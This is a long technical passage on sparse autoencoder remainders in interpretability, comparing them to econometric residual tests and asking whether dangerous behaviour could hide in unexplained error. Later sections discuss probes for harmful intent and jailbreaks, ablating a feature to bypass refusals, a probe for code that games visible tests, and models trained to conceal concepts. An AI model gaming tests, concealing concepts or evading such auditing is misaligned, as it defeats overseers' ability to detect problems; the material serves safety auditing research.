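The scores are averages over 100 prompts, and Cross-Layer TopK does best on both. But the size of the remainder predicts the other results poorly. JumpReLU, for example, leaves the most variance unexplained but has the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths that avoid error nodes. The other three methods are so close that their order could change with different prompts.

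Cross-Layer TopK also reconstructs the last nine layers worse than Per-Layer TopK, because it moves features from those layers to ones that are harder to reconstruct. Its average FVU is only 0.6 points lower, yet its replacement score is 0.04 higher. This suggests that the remainder matters more in some layers than in others, as Marks and colleagues found for different parts of a layer.

Even with the best method, 38% of the influence on the predicted word starts at error nodes, although the average influential node gets only about 10% of its direct input from them. The completeness score is somewhat reassuring for an auditor checking whether the important features have mostly explained inputs. The replacement score, which is more relevant to tracing a decision all the way back to the prompt, is much less reassuring.

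### Why the share depends on the method

The remainder carried information about the subject in the grammar task, and removing it changed many predictions. But these experiments don't give a single percentage for how much of a model's behaviour depends on the remainder, because each method measures something different.

The influence scores don't reflect whether a contribution raises or lowers the prediction. Suppose features contribute +10 and −9 to a word's score and an error node contributes +2, for a total of 3. The error node has 2/21 of the influence, or about 10%, but removing it cuts the total by two thirds. Now suppose features contribute +5 and two error nodes contribute +3 and −3. The error nodes have 6/11 of the influence, or about 55%, but removing both leaves the total at 5.

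The answer also depends on which aspect of the behaviour a researcher asks about. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The largest model they traced continued with "an" because it was already preparing to write "accountant". Features for the planned word carried only a small share of the influence on the next word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the rest came from features that make both "a" and "an" more likely.

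Yet the features for the planned word helped decide between the two. Setting them to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely when the models had got it wrong. An error node with a small share of the influence could be just as decisive. Refusing and complying may both begin with features for starting an answer, which could account for most of the influence without explaining which the model chose. Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring the difference between two verbs instead of the probability of one.

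The influence scores leave out some of the computation. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, it can't show why the model attended to one token and not another. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows the correct option's label. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information affected the answer through attention. A graph with no error nodes, which scores 1 on both measures, could have the same gap.

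Anthropic's graphs can also make the explained share look too small, because their error nodes have no incoming edges. The model computes each remainder from the prompt, but the method counts all the influence that passes through a remainder as unexplained, even if features the researcher understands produced most of it. The graphs of Marks and colleagues do include edges into error nodes, which is how the Gemma project could see that the error nodes of successive layers were strongly connected.

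Experiments that remove the remainder must put some value in its place, and the choice of value can affect the results as much as the remainder's contents. In the Gemma project, setting error nodes to zero usually did more damage than setting them to their average, which preserves whatever all the prompts have in common. But when the researchers also restored features at layer 16 or later, the model performed better with the error nodes at zero. They had expected the opposite and could not explain the result. Ameisen and colleagues cite work by Joseph Miller and others, who found that faithfulness scores can change a great deal with seemingly minor details of how researchers remove the rest of the model.

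## Testing the remainder for hidden structure

Statisticians judge a model partly by its residuals, the part of the data it leaves unexplained. If the model has captured everything systematic in the data, the residuals should look like random noise, so anything that helps predict them points to structure the model missed. Interpretability researchers can test an SAE's remainder in much the same way, without knowing in advance what it contains.

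### How economists test a residual

Suppose an economist fits a straight line y = a + bx to some data. The residual of each point is e = y − a − bx, and ordinary least squares chooses a and b to make the sum of e² as small as possible. At the minimum, a tiny change in b makes no difference to that sum, which requires

Σ x·e = 0

The same argument for a gives Σ e = 0. The residuals are therefore always uncorrelated with x, even if the true relationship is a curve, so we have to test for other patterns.

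In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe made up four data sets to show that very different data can produce the same fit. Each has 11 points, and as Rodríguez notes in *The Anscombe Datasets*, they all give the same line, y = 3 + 0.5x, and the same R² of 0.67. In the first set, the points scatter loosely around the line. In the second, they lie on a smooth curve, so the residuals are negative at both ends and positive in the middle. In the third, ten points lie exactly on a different line and an outlier pulls the fit away from it. In the fourth, ten points share one value of x, so the slope depends entirely on the eleventh. That point has a residual of zero, so a search for large residuals would miss it. All four fits leave 33% of the variance unexplained, and you can see how the sets differ only by plotting them.

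Economists also use formal tests, each aimed at one kind of pattern.

| Test | Calculation | Pattern it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Durbin–Watson (1950) | Σ(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)² / Σeₜ² | Residuals that resemble the ones just before them |
| Ramsey's RESET (1969) | Add powers of the model's own prediction to the regression and see if the fit improves | A curve that the model treated as a straight line |
| White (1980) | Regress e² on the inputs, their squares and their products | Errors whose size depends on the inputs |

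For independent residuals, the Durbin–Watson statistic is close to 2. If six successive residuals are 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 and −1, only one of the five differences is nonzero and the statistic is 4/6, or about 0.67. If they alternate between 1 and −1, it is 20/6, or about 3.3. RESET would detect Anscombe's curve because the square of the prediction adds the missing quadratic term. Durbin–Watson might miss the same curve if the points were in random order.

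### A patch or a new model

Economists long treated a bad Durbin–Watson result as a flaw in the errors and kept the model. Suppose they explain spending y in quarter t by income x, so that yₜ = βxₜ + uₜ, and find that the errors persist from one quarter to the next. The usual patch assumes that each error carries over a fraction ρ of the previous one, plus fresh noise ε:

uₜ = ρuₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Since uₜ₋₁ equals yₜ₋₁ − βxₜ₋₁, the patched model is the same as

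yₜ = βxₜ + ρyₜ₋₁ − ρβxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

A more general model lets last quarter's spending and income have any effect:

yₜ = β₀xₜ + αyₜ₋₁ + β₁xₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The patch is the special case in which β₁ = −αβ₀. Persistent errors are not evidence for that restriction, because they would also appear if people took a quarter to react to a change in income.

David Hendry and Grayham Mizon made this argument against a Bank of England study of the demand for money. *Lagged Dependent Variables Distributed Lags and Autoregressive Residuals* (Pollock, 1989) reports their view that economists must demonstrate the restriction rather than assume it. They proposed starting from a general model with many past values and simplifying it only where the data support doing so. If the restriction survives, the patch is welcome because it describes the same data with fewer parameters, hence the title of their 1978 paper, *Serial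 Correlation as a Convenient Simplification, not a Nuisance*. But Hendry thought it usually would not survive. In Ericsson's *The ET Interview*, he recalled being surprised in the mid-1970s that few American econometricians realised that such errors "typically indicated mis-specification".

McGuirk and Spanos (2004), in *Revisiting Error Autocorrelation Correction*, tried the patch on 10,000 simulated data sets of 100 periods each, generated from a general model that broke the restriction. The coefficient on last period's input was −0.94 instead of the −0.44 needed for the patch to be valid. The true effect of the current input was 0.75. The average estimate was 0.02 without the patch and 0.87 with it. The patched average was closer to the true effect, but the patched model's estimates were so unreliable that a 5% test rejected the true value in 92% of the data sets. The Durbin–Watson test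 detected a problem in only 41% of them, while a broader test of whether last period's spending and inputs predicted the residual detected one in all of them. When the restriction did hold, the patch worked well.

Pollock objected that Hendry and Mizon's general model itself assumes that the effects of noise fade in much the same way as the effects of the input. In an example where they faded differently, the true long-run effect was 6.7, but the general model's estimate was 3.3. The patched version gave almost the same wrong estimate, so a comparison between the two would probably have favoured the patch. A patterned residual is good evidence that a model is wrong, but it doesn't show which replacement is right.

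### Predicting an SAE's remainder from the activation

Least squares leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with the regression's inputs. A well-trained SAE decoder works roughly like a regression of the activation on the feature strengths, so the remainder should be nearly uncorrelated with those strengths. It can still be strongly correlated with the activation, so testing for that correlation can be informative.

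However, the statistician's standard can't apply literally. The remainder, x − SAE(x), is a function of x, so a flexible enough predictor will always succeed. A more informative test is how simple a predictor can be and still do well.

Engels and colleagues tried the simplest kind, a linear map. They used public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, fitted each map on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the remainder's variance, depending on the SAE. Shrinkage was not the main reason the remainder was predictable. If the SAEs had only made every activation too short, the predicted remainder would have pointed in the same direction as the activation, but the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

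To judge these percentages, we need to know what missing features alone would produce. Suppose an SAE captures a share q of the variance perfectly, and the rest consists of features it lacks. If the missing features lie at right angles to the found ones, a linear map can pick them out and predict 100% of the remainder. If they are independent of the found features but spread over the same directions in the same proportions, the best linear map multiplies the activation by 1 − q and predicts a share 1 − q of the remainder, which is 20% for an SAE that leaves 20% unexplained. So a result of 72% suggests that the SAE misses some directions almost entirely, while a result of 15% may be no more than overlap would produce. Engels and colleagues also found that the map did worse for SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active features. The overlap calculation predicts the same trend, because these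 SAEs leave less unexplained.

The size of the remainder was easier to predict than its direction. A linear probe on the activation typically explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the remainder's squared length, though it did worse in the first and last few layers. White's test is designed to detect the same kind of dependence. Except in the first few layers, the activation was a much better predictor of the remainder's size than the token's identity, the activation's length, the number of active features or the model's loss.

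Missing features would explain this result well. Suppose their directions are at right angles and each feature is either off or on at a fixed strength. A missing feature of strength 3 then adds 9 to the squared length of the remainder whenever it is on. A probe that gives the feature's direction a weight of 3 also adds 3 × 3 = 9 to its prediction, so the prediction is exact. If strengths vary or directions overlap, the prediction is only approximate.

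Engels and colleagues also found that they could predict a larger SAE's squared error on each token well by multiplying a smaller SAE's error on that token by a single constant. Large and small SAEs therefore have their largest errors on mostly the same tokens. If the larger SAE had mainly filled in particular missing concepts, we would expect its error to fall sharply on tokens containing those concepts and hardly at all elsewhere.

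### The linear and nonlinear parts of the remainder

If B is the best linear map, the remainder splits into two parts:

r(x) = Bx + (r(x) − Bx)

Engels and colleagues call Bx the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. In a middle layer of each Gemma model, they compared SAEs with about the same number of active features but very different dictionary sizes. The total error shrank as the dictionary grew, but the nonlinear error stayed nearly constant as a share of the activation's variance. In other layers this share fell somewhat, although there were fewer SAEs to compare.

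They then compared the two parts in several ways, mostly using SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

| Test | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|
| Larger dictionary, about 60 active features | Shrinks | Nearly constant |
| Share that a new SAE trained on it leaves unexplained | 54% | 59% |
| Interpretability of the new SAE's features | About 5 points higher | About 5 points lower |
| Effect on the model's loss | In proportion to its size, or slightly more | In proportion to its size |
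| Better search for active features | Shrinks slightly | Hardly changes |

The nonlinear part is not harmless noise, because putting it back into the model reduced the loss by about as much as its size would suggest. In other respects, the linear and nonlinear parts differ less than their names imply. The gap between the new SAEs was only 5 points, and even the linear part was hard to learn, since an SAE trained only on it left more than half of it unexplained.

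From these results, Engels and colleagues suggest dividing the remainder in a way that accommodates each of the main views of it. The part that shrinks as the dictionary grows would be missing features. Their fitted curve for the total error levels off above the nonlinear part, so some linear error would remain however large the dictionary, and they attribute this to a dense component that a sparse code can't express. Most of the nonlinear part would be error that the SAE introduces. The better search did not reduce this part much, so if they are right, the SAE probably isn't just choosing the wrong active features from an otherwise good dictionary.

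The nonlinear error is the part of the SAE's own output that isn't linear in the activation, with its sign reversed. The activation x is a linear function of itself, so what remains of x − SAE(x) after subtracting B's prediction comes entirely from SAE(x). This holds by algebra whatever the network does, like the accounting identity behind the productivity residual. A perfect SAE would have no nonlinear error, so the quantity does measure a shortcoming of the SAE, but it isn't evidence that the model's activations contain anything nonlinear.

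Missing features can appear in the nonlinear part too. When features overlap as in the calculation above, the linear map leaves unexplained error equal to a share q(1 − q) of the activation's variance. An SAE that explains 80% of the variance would have a nonlinear error of 16%, out of a total error of 20%, even though the whole remainder is ordinary missing features.

Engels and colleagues seem to have run into this problem when they tested their method on artificial data. They first built activations from the features of a real SAE and added noise either to the activations, to imitate a dense component, or to the reconstructions, to imitate SAE errors. Their estimates of the two correlated with the added amounts at 0.98 and 0.90. Next they built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions and imitated an SAE by leaving some of them out. They added no noise, so the nonlinear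 part should not have depended on how many directions they left out. But it followed a parabola that peaked in the middle, as q(1 − q) does. They argue that random directions are a poor stand-in for real features, and other research supports this.

Overlap doesn't explain everything, though. If it did, the nonlinear part would fall from 21% to 16% as the variance explained by an SAE rose from 70% to 80%, but in the middle layers it hardly changed. The constant is therefore evidence of something that larger dictionaries don't fix, at least in those layers.

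Adding Bx to the SAE's output would remove up to 72% of the unexplained variance, but researchers could do this without learning anything from the linear part. For Gemma 2 9B, B has about 13 million weights and no named parts. Hendry and Mizon would have called this correction a patch. To justify it as a model, researchers would have to show that the predictable part occupies a few stable directions, and then find out what the network uses them for.

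### What an optimal dictionary may leave behind

Even an SAE that minimises its loss perfectly leaves a remainder, because encoding some patterns would raise the penalty more than it would reduce the error. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, June 2026) gives a theory of which patterns these can be. It assumes the best possible encoder and a loss equal to the squared error plus 2λ times the sum of the feature strengths.

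Suppose the remainder contains a pattern with direction u. Its strength on each token is s, measured from its average, and the variance of s is σ². The SAE could try adding a small multiple εs to the strength of an existing feature with direction d. This reduces the squared error by about 2εσ² cos(u, d), where cos is the cosine similarity. But feature strengths can't be negative. Where the feature is off and s is below zero, the SAE must first raise the feature's strength on all tokens by a constant, and it pays the penalty for doing so. It could also try subtracting the pattern. Neither change lowers the loss if

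−λ·s_max ≤ σ² cos(u, d) ≤ −λ·s_min

where s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest values of s on tokens where the feature is off.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and a concept appears on 1% of tokens with strength 1. Then s is 0.99 when the concept is present and −0.01 when it is absent, and σ² is 0.0099. If the concept is unrelated to the feature, it is sometimes present while the feature is off, and the condition holds whenever cos(u, d) is below about 0.1. An optimal dictionary can therefore leave a rare, unrelated concept in the remainder, provided that no existing feature's direction is too similar to the concept's.

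The result is different if the concept is "labrador" and the feature is "dog". Labradors never appear while "dog" is off, so s_min and s_max are both −0.01, and the condition holds only if cos(u, d) is almost exactly 0.1. At any other angle, including a right angle, the SAE can lower its loss by mixing some of the labrador pattern into "dog". So an optimal dictionary tends to distort a general feature rather than leave a special case of it untouched in the remainder.

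If the SAE can also add new features, the limit is stricter. A new feature that points along one token's remainder reduces the squared error at a rate of twice the remainder's length, while the penalty rises at a rate of 2λ. So if the dictionary has enough room, no token's remainder is longer than λ at the optimum. A longer remainder means the dictionary is too small or training stopped short of the optimum.

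Dorrell applied the theory to GPT-2 small SAEs trained on web text. On web text, a related condition on pairs of features held for all 14 million pairs tested. On computer code, the remainder violated its own condition for SAEs of several sizes. The clearest failures involved features that respond to formatting or raw bytes on web pages but to whitespace in code. The remainder on code evidently contained patterns that the SAEs could usefully have encoded if they had been trained on code.

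This makes the condition an easy way to check whether a public SAE suits the text an auditor cares about. Failing the check doesn't show what the missing pattern means, and passing is even weaker evidence, because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Dorrell derived them for the L1 penalty of early SAEs, so they don't directly apply to TopK SAEs.

### Agreement between training runs

Even a small remainder with no visible pattern would not show that the dictionary contains the right features. Two features at right angles can reproduce every point in a plane, and so can the same pair rotated by 45 degrees. Both pairs leave no remainder, but their features differ. Researchers can look for this ambiguity by retraining the SAE from a different random starting point, called a seed.

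Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so an interpretable feature may still be absent from another run.

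Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap. These are also the usual ways to shrink the remainder, so an SAE can improve on remainder size while getting worse on overlap. Longer training increased the overlap.

Two papers at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, show how much longer that training may need to be. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the average similarity between each feature and its best match in another run kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to 0.73. Random dictionaries would score about 0.30, because with so many directions in a 128-dimensional space, some pairs are bound to lie fairly close together. Liu found a similar delay in three Pythia models.

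The other paper, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, reports that when compute is limited, an SAE's reconstruction can appear to have converged while its features agree across runs hardly better than random directions. Further training brought the directions closer together, but agreement about when the features are active and what they do lagged behind. A developer who stops training when the error levels off may therefore publish a dictionary whose features depend largely on the random seed.

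Disagreement between runs is less of a problem if the features that change don't matter much. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable features were active less often and mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

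The individual unstable features changed between runs, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time. This suggests that the SAEs found the same structure and divided it up differently, although the region's effective size was about 60% of the layer's dimensions, and two regions that large overlap considerably by chance. The shared region also does little to support an auditor's safety claim if that claim depends on one particular feature within it.

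Reproducible features can also be wrong, since every run could make the same mistake. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all common ones, while the TopK SAE recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them and the others almost none, at a similar level of variance explained.

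Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs for real models with some of their weights fixed at random values or kept near them. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance and scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 85% and 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. One version let each feature move until its cosine similarity with its random starting direction fell to 0.8, which leaves room for a substantial learned component. Even so, a dictionary that has learned much less than usual can apparently pass the standard tests. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

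### Which checks to run, and in what order

It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, because a simple problem, such as a dictionary that doesn't suit the text, can make every later check fail.

1. Plot the size of the remainder by token, position and type of text. As with Anscombe's data, this can show that a good average hides a few extreme tokens or a whole subject that the SAE handles badly.
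2. Predict the remainder from the activation with a linear map, and test the map on new text. If it does much better than the share of variance the SAE leaves unexplained, the SAE is probably missing whole directions. If most of the predictable part lies along a few directions, a dense component is likely.
3. Add squares and products of feature strengths to the predictors, in the spirit of RESET. This could reveal something the model represents only when two features occur together.
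4. Compare the remainders of neighbouring tokens and of successive layers, as Durbin–Watson compares successive residuals. Similar remainders along a text suggest information that persists from token to token. Similar remainders across layers may mean that the model builds a feature in several steps, or simply that the residual stream carries the same missed information forward.
5. Retrain the SAE from several seeds until agreement stops rising, and compare the result with random dictionaries. Compare the remainders as well as the features. If different runs leave the same remainder, the cause is probably something that no dictionary of this kind and size captures. If the remainders differ, much of the error comes from choices that each run made by accident.
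6. Plant a known pattern in artificial activations and repeat the checks, to find out which patterns they can detect. Without this step, a clean result may only mean that the test was weak, as Durbin–Watson was in the simulations by McGuirk and Spanos.

Researchers should look at an effect's size as well as its statistical significance. An SAE can supply millions of observations, whereas economists often have about a hundred. With 97,000 test tokens, a predictor that explains 0.01% of the variance would be statistically significant but would hardly matter for the average token.

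The remainder can pass the linear test and still contain structure that depends on the properties tested. Suppose two properties of a text, a and b, are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, independently of each other, and the remainder contains their product ab. The product is uncorrelated with a and with b, so a linear map from the two cannot predict it, although together they determine it completely. The check with products would detect this case but miss a product of three properties. The number of combinations grows so fast with the number of properties that nobody can test them all.

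A pattern also has to occur in the test data for these checks to find it. One that appears once in a million tokens has only about a 9% chance of appearing in a sample of 97,000. None of these checks can show whether the model uses a pattern. Showing that requires experiments that change the remainder.

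## Whether something dangerous can fit inside a small remainder

Even if a dictionary explains 90% or 99% of the variance in a model's activations, an auditor can't conclude from this that there is little room left for anything dangerous. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is an average over all tokens, and a dangerous behaviour may depend on very few of them.

### What one rare feature adds to the average

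Suppose a dictionary lacks a feature that is active on a fraction p of tokens. When the feature is active, its squared size is a share s of the activations' variance. It then adds

p × s

to the FVU. If p is one in a million and s is 10%, the feature adds one ten-millionth, so an FVU of 10% becomes 10.00001%. Yet the feature is far from faint on the tokens where it appears, since its length there is about a third of a typical activation's (√0.1 ≈ 0.32).

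| The missing feature is active on | Percentage points added to FVU | Such features that fit in an FVU of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 100 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1 token in 10,000 | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| 1 token in a million | 0.00001 | 1 million |

With a million such features, each active on one token in a million, an average of one is active per token, which accounts for the whole 10% of unexplained variance. Even reducing the FVU to 1%, a remarkable improvement, would leave room for 100,000 of them. These figures are upper limits on how many could fit, not estimates of how many exist. Any such feature that does exist would activate about a million times a day in a service that generates a trillion tokens a day.

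As the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues showed, an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing most of the true features.

### Errors on single tokens

The error on a single token is more informative than the average. If a dictionary usually leaves 10% unexplained, the missing feature raises this to about 20% on the token where it is active, which is easy to see in a plot of individual errors. Averages hide such tokens. For example, one SAE might leave 10% unexplained on every token, while another leaves 9.9% on nearly all of them and 100% on one in a thousand. Both have an FVU of about 10%, but the second explains nothing on those rare tokens. An auditor should therefore ask for the largest errors and the text on which they occur. A sample needs about 3 million tokens to have a 95% chance of including a one-in-a-million event, and ordinary text may never include a secret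 phrase that triggers the behaviour.

Even measuring the error on the right token can miss a weak signal. Suppose the usual 10% error is noise spread evenly over 4,096 directions, so each direction holds about 0.0024% of the variance. A signal along one direction with a squared size of 0.1% of the variance would be 6.4 times as large as the typical noise in that direction, and a later layer could read it reliably. But the total error on the token would rise only from 10% to 10.1%, and random variation between tokens would typically be about twice that increase.

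There is also some evidence that the size of the error on a particular text is a poor guide to how well the features explain the model's behaviour there. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tests how well the separate effects of features predict their combined effect, using six SAEs for Gemma 3 1B and three simple tasks, including subject–verb agreement. Across prompts, the rank correlation between FVU and mistakes about the direction of the combined effect was between −0.11 and −0.01, so these predictions were no better on prompts with smaller remainders.

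### How economists test for an omitted factor

Economists also can't rule out factors they haven't measured, like those that complicate studies of the pay gap, so they calculate how strong such a factor would have to be to overturn a result.

Altonji, Elder and Taber (2005) studied whether Catholic schools improve pupils' education. Pupils at these schools differ from others in ways that researchers can measure, such as their parents' education, and in ways they can't, such as motivation. The economists compared the two. If the measured characteristics are like a random sample of everything that matters, the unmeasured ones should be about as closely related to the choice of school as the measured ones are. A result is fairly safe if the unmeasured characteristics would have to be several times more closely related to that choice than the measured ones to explain the result away.

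Oster (2019), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, pointed out that this comparison should also take account of how much the measured factors explain. Let b₀ be the estimated effect without controls and b₁ the estimate with them, and let R₀ and R₁ be the shares of variance explained in each case. In a simplified form, the corrected effect is

b₁ − δ · (b₀ − b₁) · (R_max − R₁) / (R₁ − R₀)

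where R_max is the share that a complete list of factors would explain, and δ is the strength of selection on unmeasured factors relative to measured ones. Suppose controls reduce an effect from 5 to 4 and raise the explained share from 0.1 to 0.4. With δ = 1, the corrected effect is 3.6 if a complete list would explain 0.52, but only 2 if it would explain everything. An estimate that barely changes when controls are added is therefore less reassuring when there is a lot left to explain.

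Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making Sense of Sensitivity*, express the required strength as a single number, the robustness value:

RV = ½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), with f² = R² / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the outcome's variation, after controls, that the cause of interest explains. Suppose an SAE feature explains 20% of the variation in how strongly a model tends to refuse requests. Then f² is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the robustness value is ½(√1.0625 − 0.25) ≈ 0.39. An omitted factor can't reduce the estimated effect to zero if it explains less than 39% of the leftover variation in each of the feature and refusals. Researchers then compare this threshold with the factors they have measured. If the strongest of those explains 5% of each, an omitted factor would have to be much stronger than any of them to eliminate the effect.

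This comparison is unsafe for neural networks because it judges the unseen parts by the seen ones. An SAE's features are not a random sample, since training selects the ones that reduce the error most. The model's own training could also affect what stays unseen, because developers who remove every problem they can see may end up selecting models whose problems are hidden. The unseen parts could then be much more harmful than the features in the dictionary would suggest.

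Like the estimate from the drug trial, the robustness value describes an average effect and doesn't rule out rare exceptions. Sensitivity analysis can therefore support the claim that a feature generally promotes refusal, but not the claim that the model always refuses.

### Comparing probes on activations and reconstructions

Researchers can test whether a reconstruction has lost a particular kind of information by training a probe, a simple classifier, on the raw activation and another on the reconstruction, then measuring how much worse the second one does. A probe that succeeds on the remainder is weak evidence of a loss, because the same information may also be in the reconstruction. For example, if an SAE makes every activation 10% too short but is otherwise perfect, the remainder is a tenth of the activation. A probe could then read everything from the remainder, although nothing is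 missing from the reconstruction.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this comparison in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025). They trained probes at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B to detect users with harmful intentions. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, texts meant to get round a model's safeguards. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those that only asked the model to count the words in a harmful request.

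The researchers then tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other collections, with jailbreaks and innocuous tasks that had not appeared in training. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. The probe on raw activations scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes on reconstructions scored lower, by the amounts shown in the table.

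| SAE | Loss on held-out familiar prompts | Loss on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| The same, further trained on chats | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On unfamiliar prompts, the probe on Gemma Scope's reconstructions misranked about 1 pair in 20, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for the probe on raw activations. This loss in ranking accuracy was about 27 times as large as on familiar prompts, where an auditor would have found almost nothing wrong. The reconstruction may have kept several cues that work on familiar prompts but lost part of the signal that carries over to new jailbreaks.

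Probes that could use only a few SAE features did less well. A probe using a single feature could not fit even the training data. Probes using five or more features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but transferred less well to new ones. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts to rely less on spurious patterns in the training data.

Marks, who led the work on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected in the discussion of the post that even a perfect SAE might not help such probes. In his view, these experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, not whether the SAE has found everything. This is a good objection to conclusions drawn from the probes with few features. It applies much less to the probes on reconstructions, which could use everything the SAE had preserved. Their lower scores suggest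 that the SAE lost useful information, though they don't show that the model uses that information.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested probes on 113 datasets. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary probing methods, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on new data. With plenty of training data, an SAE probe scored best on validation data for 14 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on new data. SAE probes also gave no consistent advantage when data was scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), Heindrich, Torr and colleagues found that probes on raw activations outperformed SAE features at recognising whether a question can be answered.

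Kantamneni and colleagues examined a dictionary feature described as "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase in English with a score of 0.99, but its score fell to 0.64 on French translations, and it wasn't active on the French for "living room" at all. An auditor who relied on a similar feature for a dangerous subject might miss that subject in another language. If the model represents the French phrase, it must do so in other features or in the remainder, and this test doesn't show which. Raw activations didn't always work better than dictionary features, though, since a single feature for ungrammatical text identified mislabelled sentences better than an ordinary probe did.

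### Refusal, cheating and planted secrets

Refusal is a useful test case because researchers can compute a "refusal direction" without an SAE, by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs for a small Qwen chat model, one on web text and one on chats. On chats, the web SAE explained 75% of the variance and the chat SAE 81%. The web SAE recovered 95% of the loss and the chat SAE 96%.

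Despite these similar scores, the two SAEs differed greatly in how well they captured the refusal direction. When the researchers rebuilt the direction from a few features of each dictionary, they needed more than 32 features from the web SAE to do better than a single feature from the chat SAE. Removing that one chat feature from the model also bypassed refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself. The study covered only one small model and one SAE of each kind, but it shows that two SAEs can differ by only a few points of explained variance even when one lacks a clear feature for an important behaviour.

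The most direct evidence about the remainder comes from a probe for cheating on programming tasks. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an existing probe for Qwen3-8B that distinguishes correct code from code that only contains the expected answers to the visible tests. The probe's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, so it splits exactly into a part from the reconstruction and a part from the remainder. With a Qwen-Scope SAE, the reconstruction contributed 1.00 and the remainder 2.84, or 74% of the total.

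Removing the 50 SAE features that contributed most to the probe's score changed 32.7% of its classifications when it was applied to the reconstruction, but only 2.1% when it was applied to the raw activation. A researcher working only with reconstructions would have thought that these features explained the probe, although most of what it relied on was outside them.

However, the 74% depends on the probe used. Another probe might detect the same information in the reconstruction, and part of the 2.84 could be a constant shared by honest and dishonest code. The test also doesn't show that the model uses this part of the remainder when it cheats.

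The remainder can also contain concepts that researchers already know. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training, using crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models. If a concept is weaker in the original model, an L1 penalty can reduce its direction there to zero. The concept is then left in the original model's remainder, and chat training appears to have created it. Minder and colleagues checked for this by measuring how well each supposedly new feature fitted the two models' remainders. For some features, the fitted strength in the original model was up to about half that in the chat model. With a TopK-style crosscoder it was close to zero, so that crosscoder had captured the concepts that the L1 version left in the remainder.

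*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines models trained to conceal a particular concept. Linear probes could usually identify the concept from the models' raw activations, even when the conversation was about something else. But each concept belonged to a different set of trained models, so the probes may have detected differences between the models instead of the concepts. The paper also doesn't compare probe results on SAE reconstructions and remainders, so it doesn't show whether an SAE would have captured the concealed concept.

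### Larger errors on unfamiliar inputs

A dangerous behaviour may appear only on unusual text, where SAEs tend to work less well. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) report in *At the Edge of Understanding* that unfamiliar inputs often have a larger reconstruction error and activate more features. They trained a small model on children's stories without typos, then gave it stories with typos. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features were active in a middle layer than on clean text.

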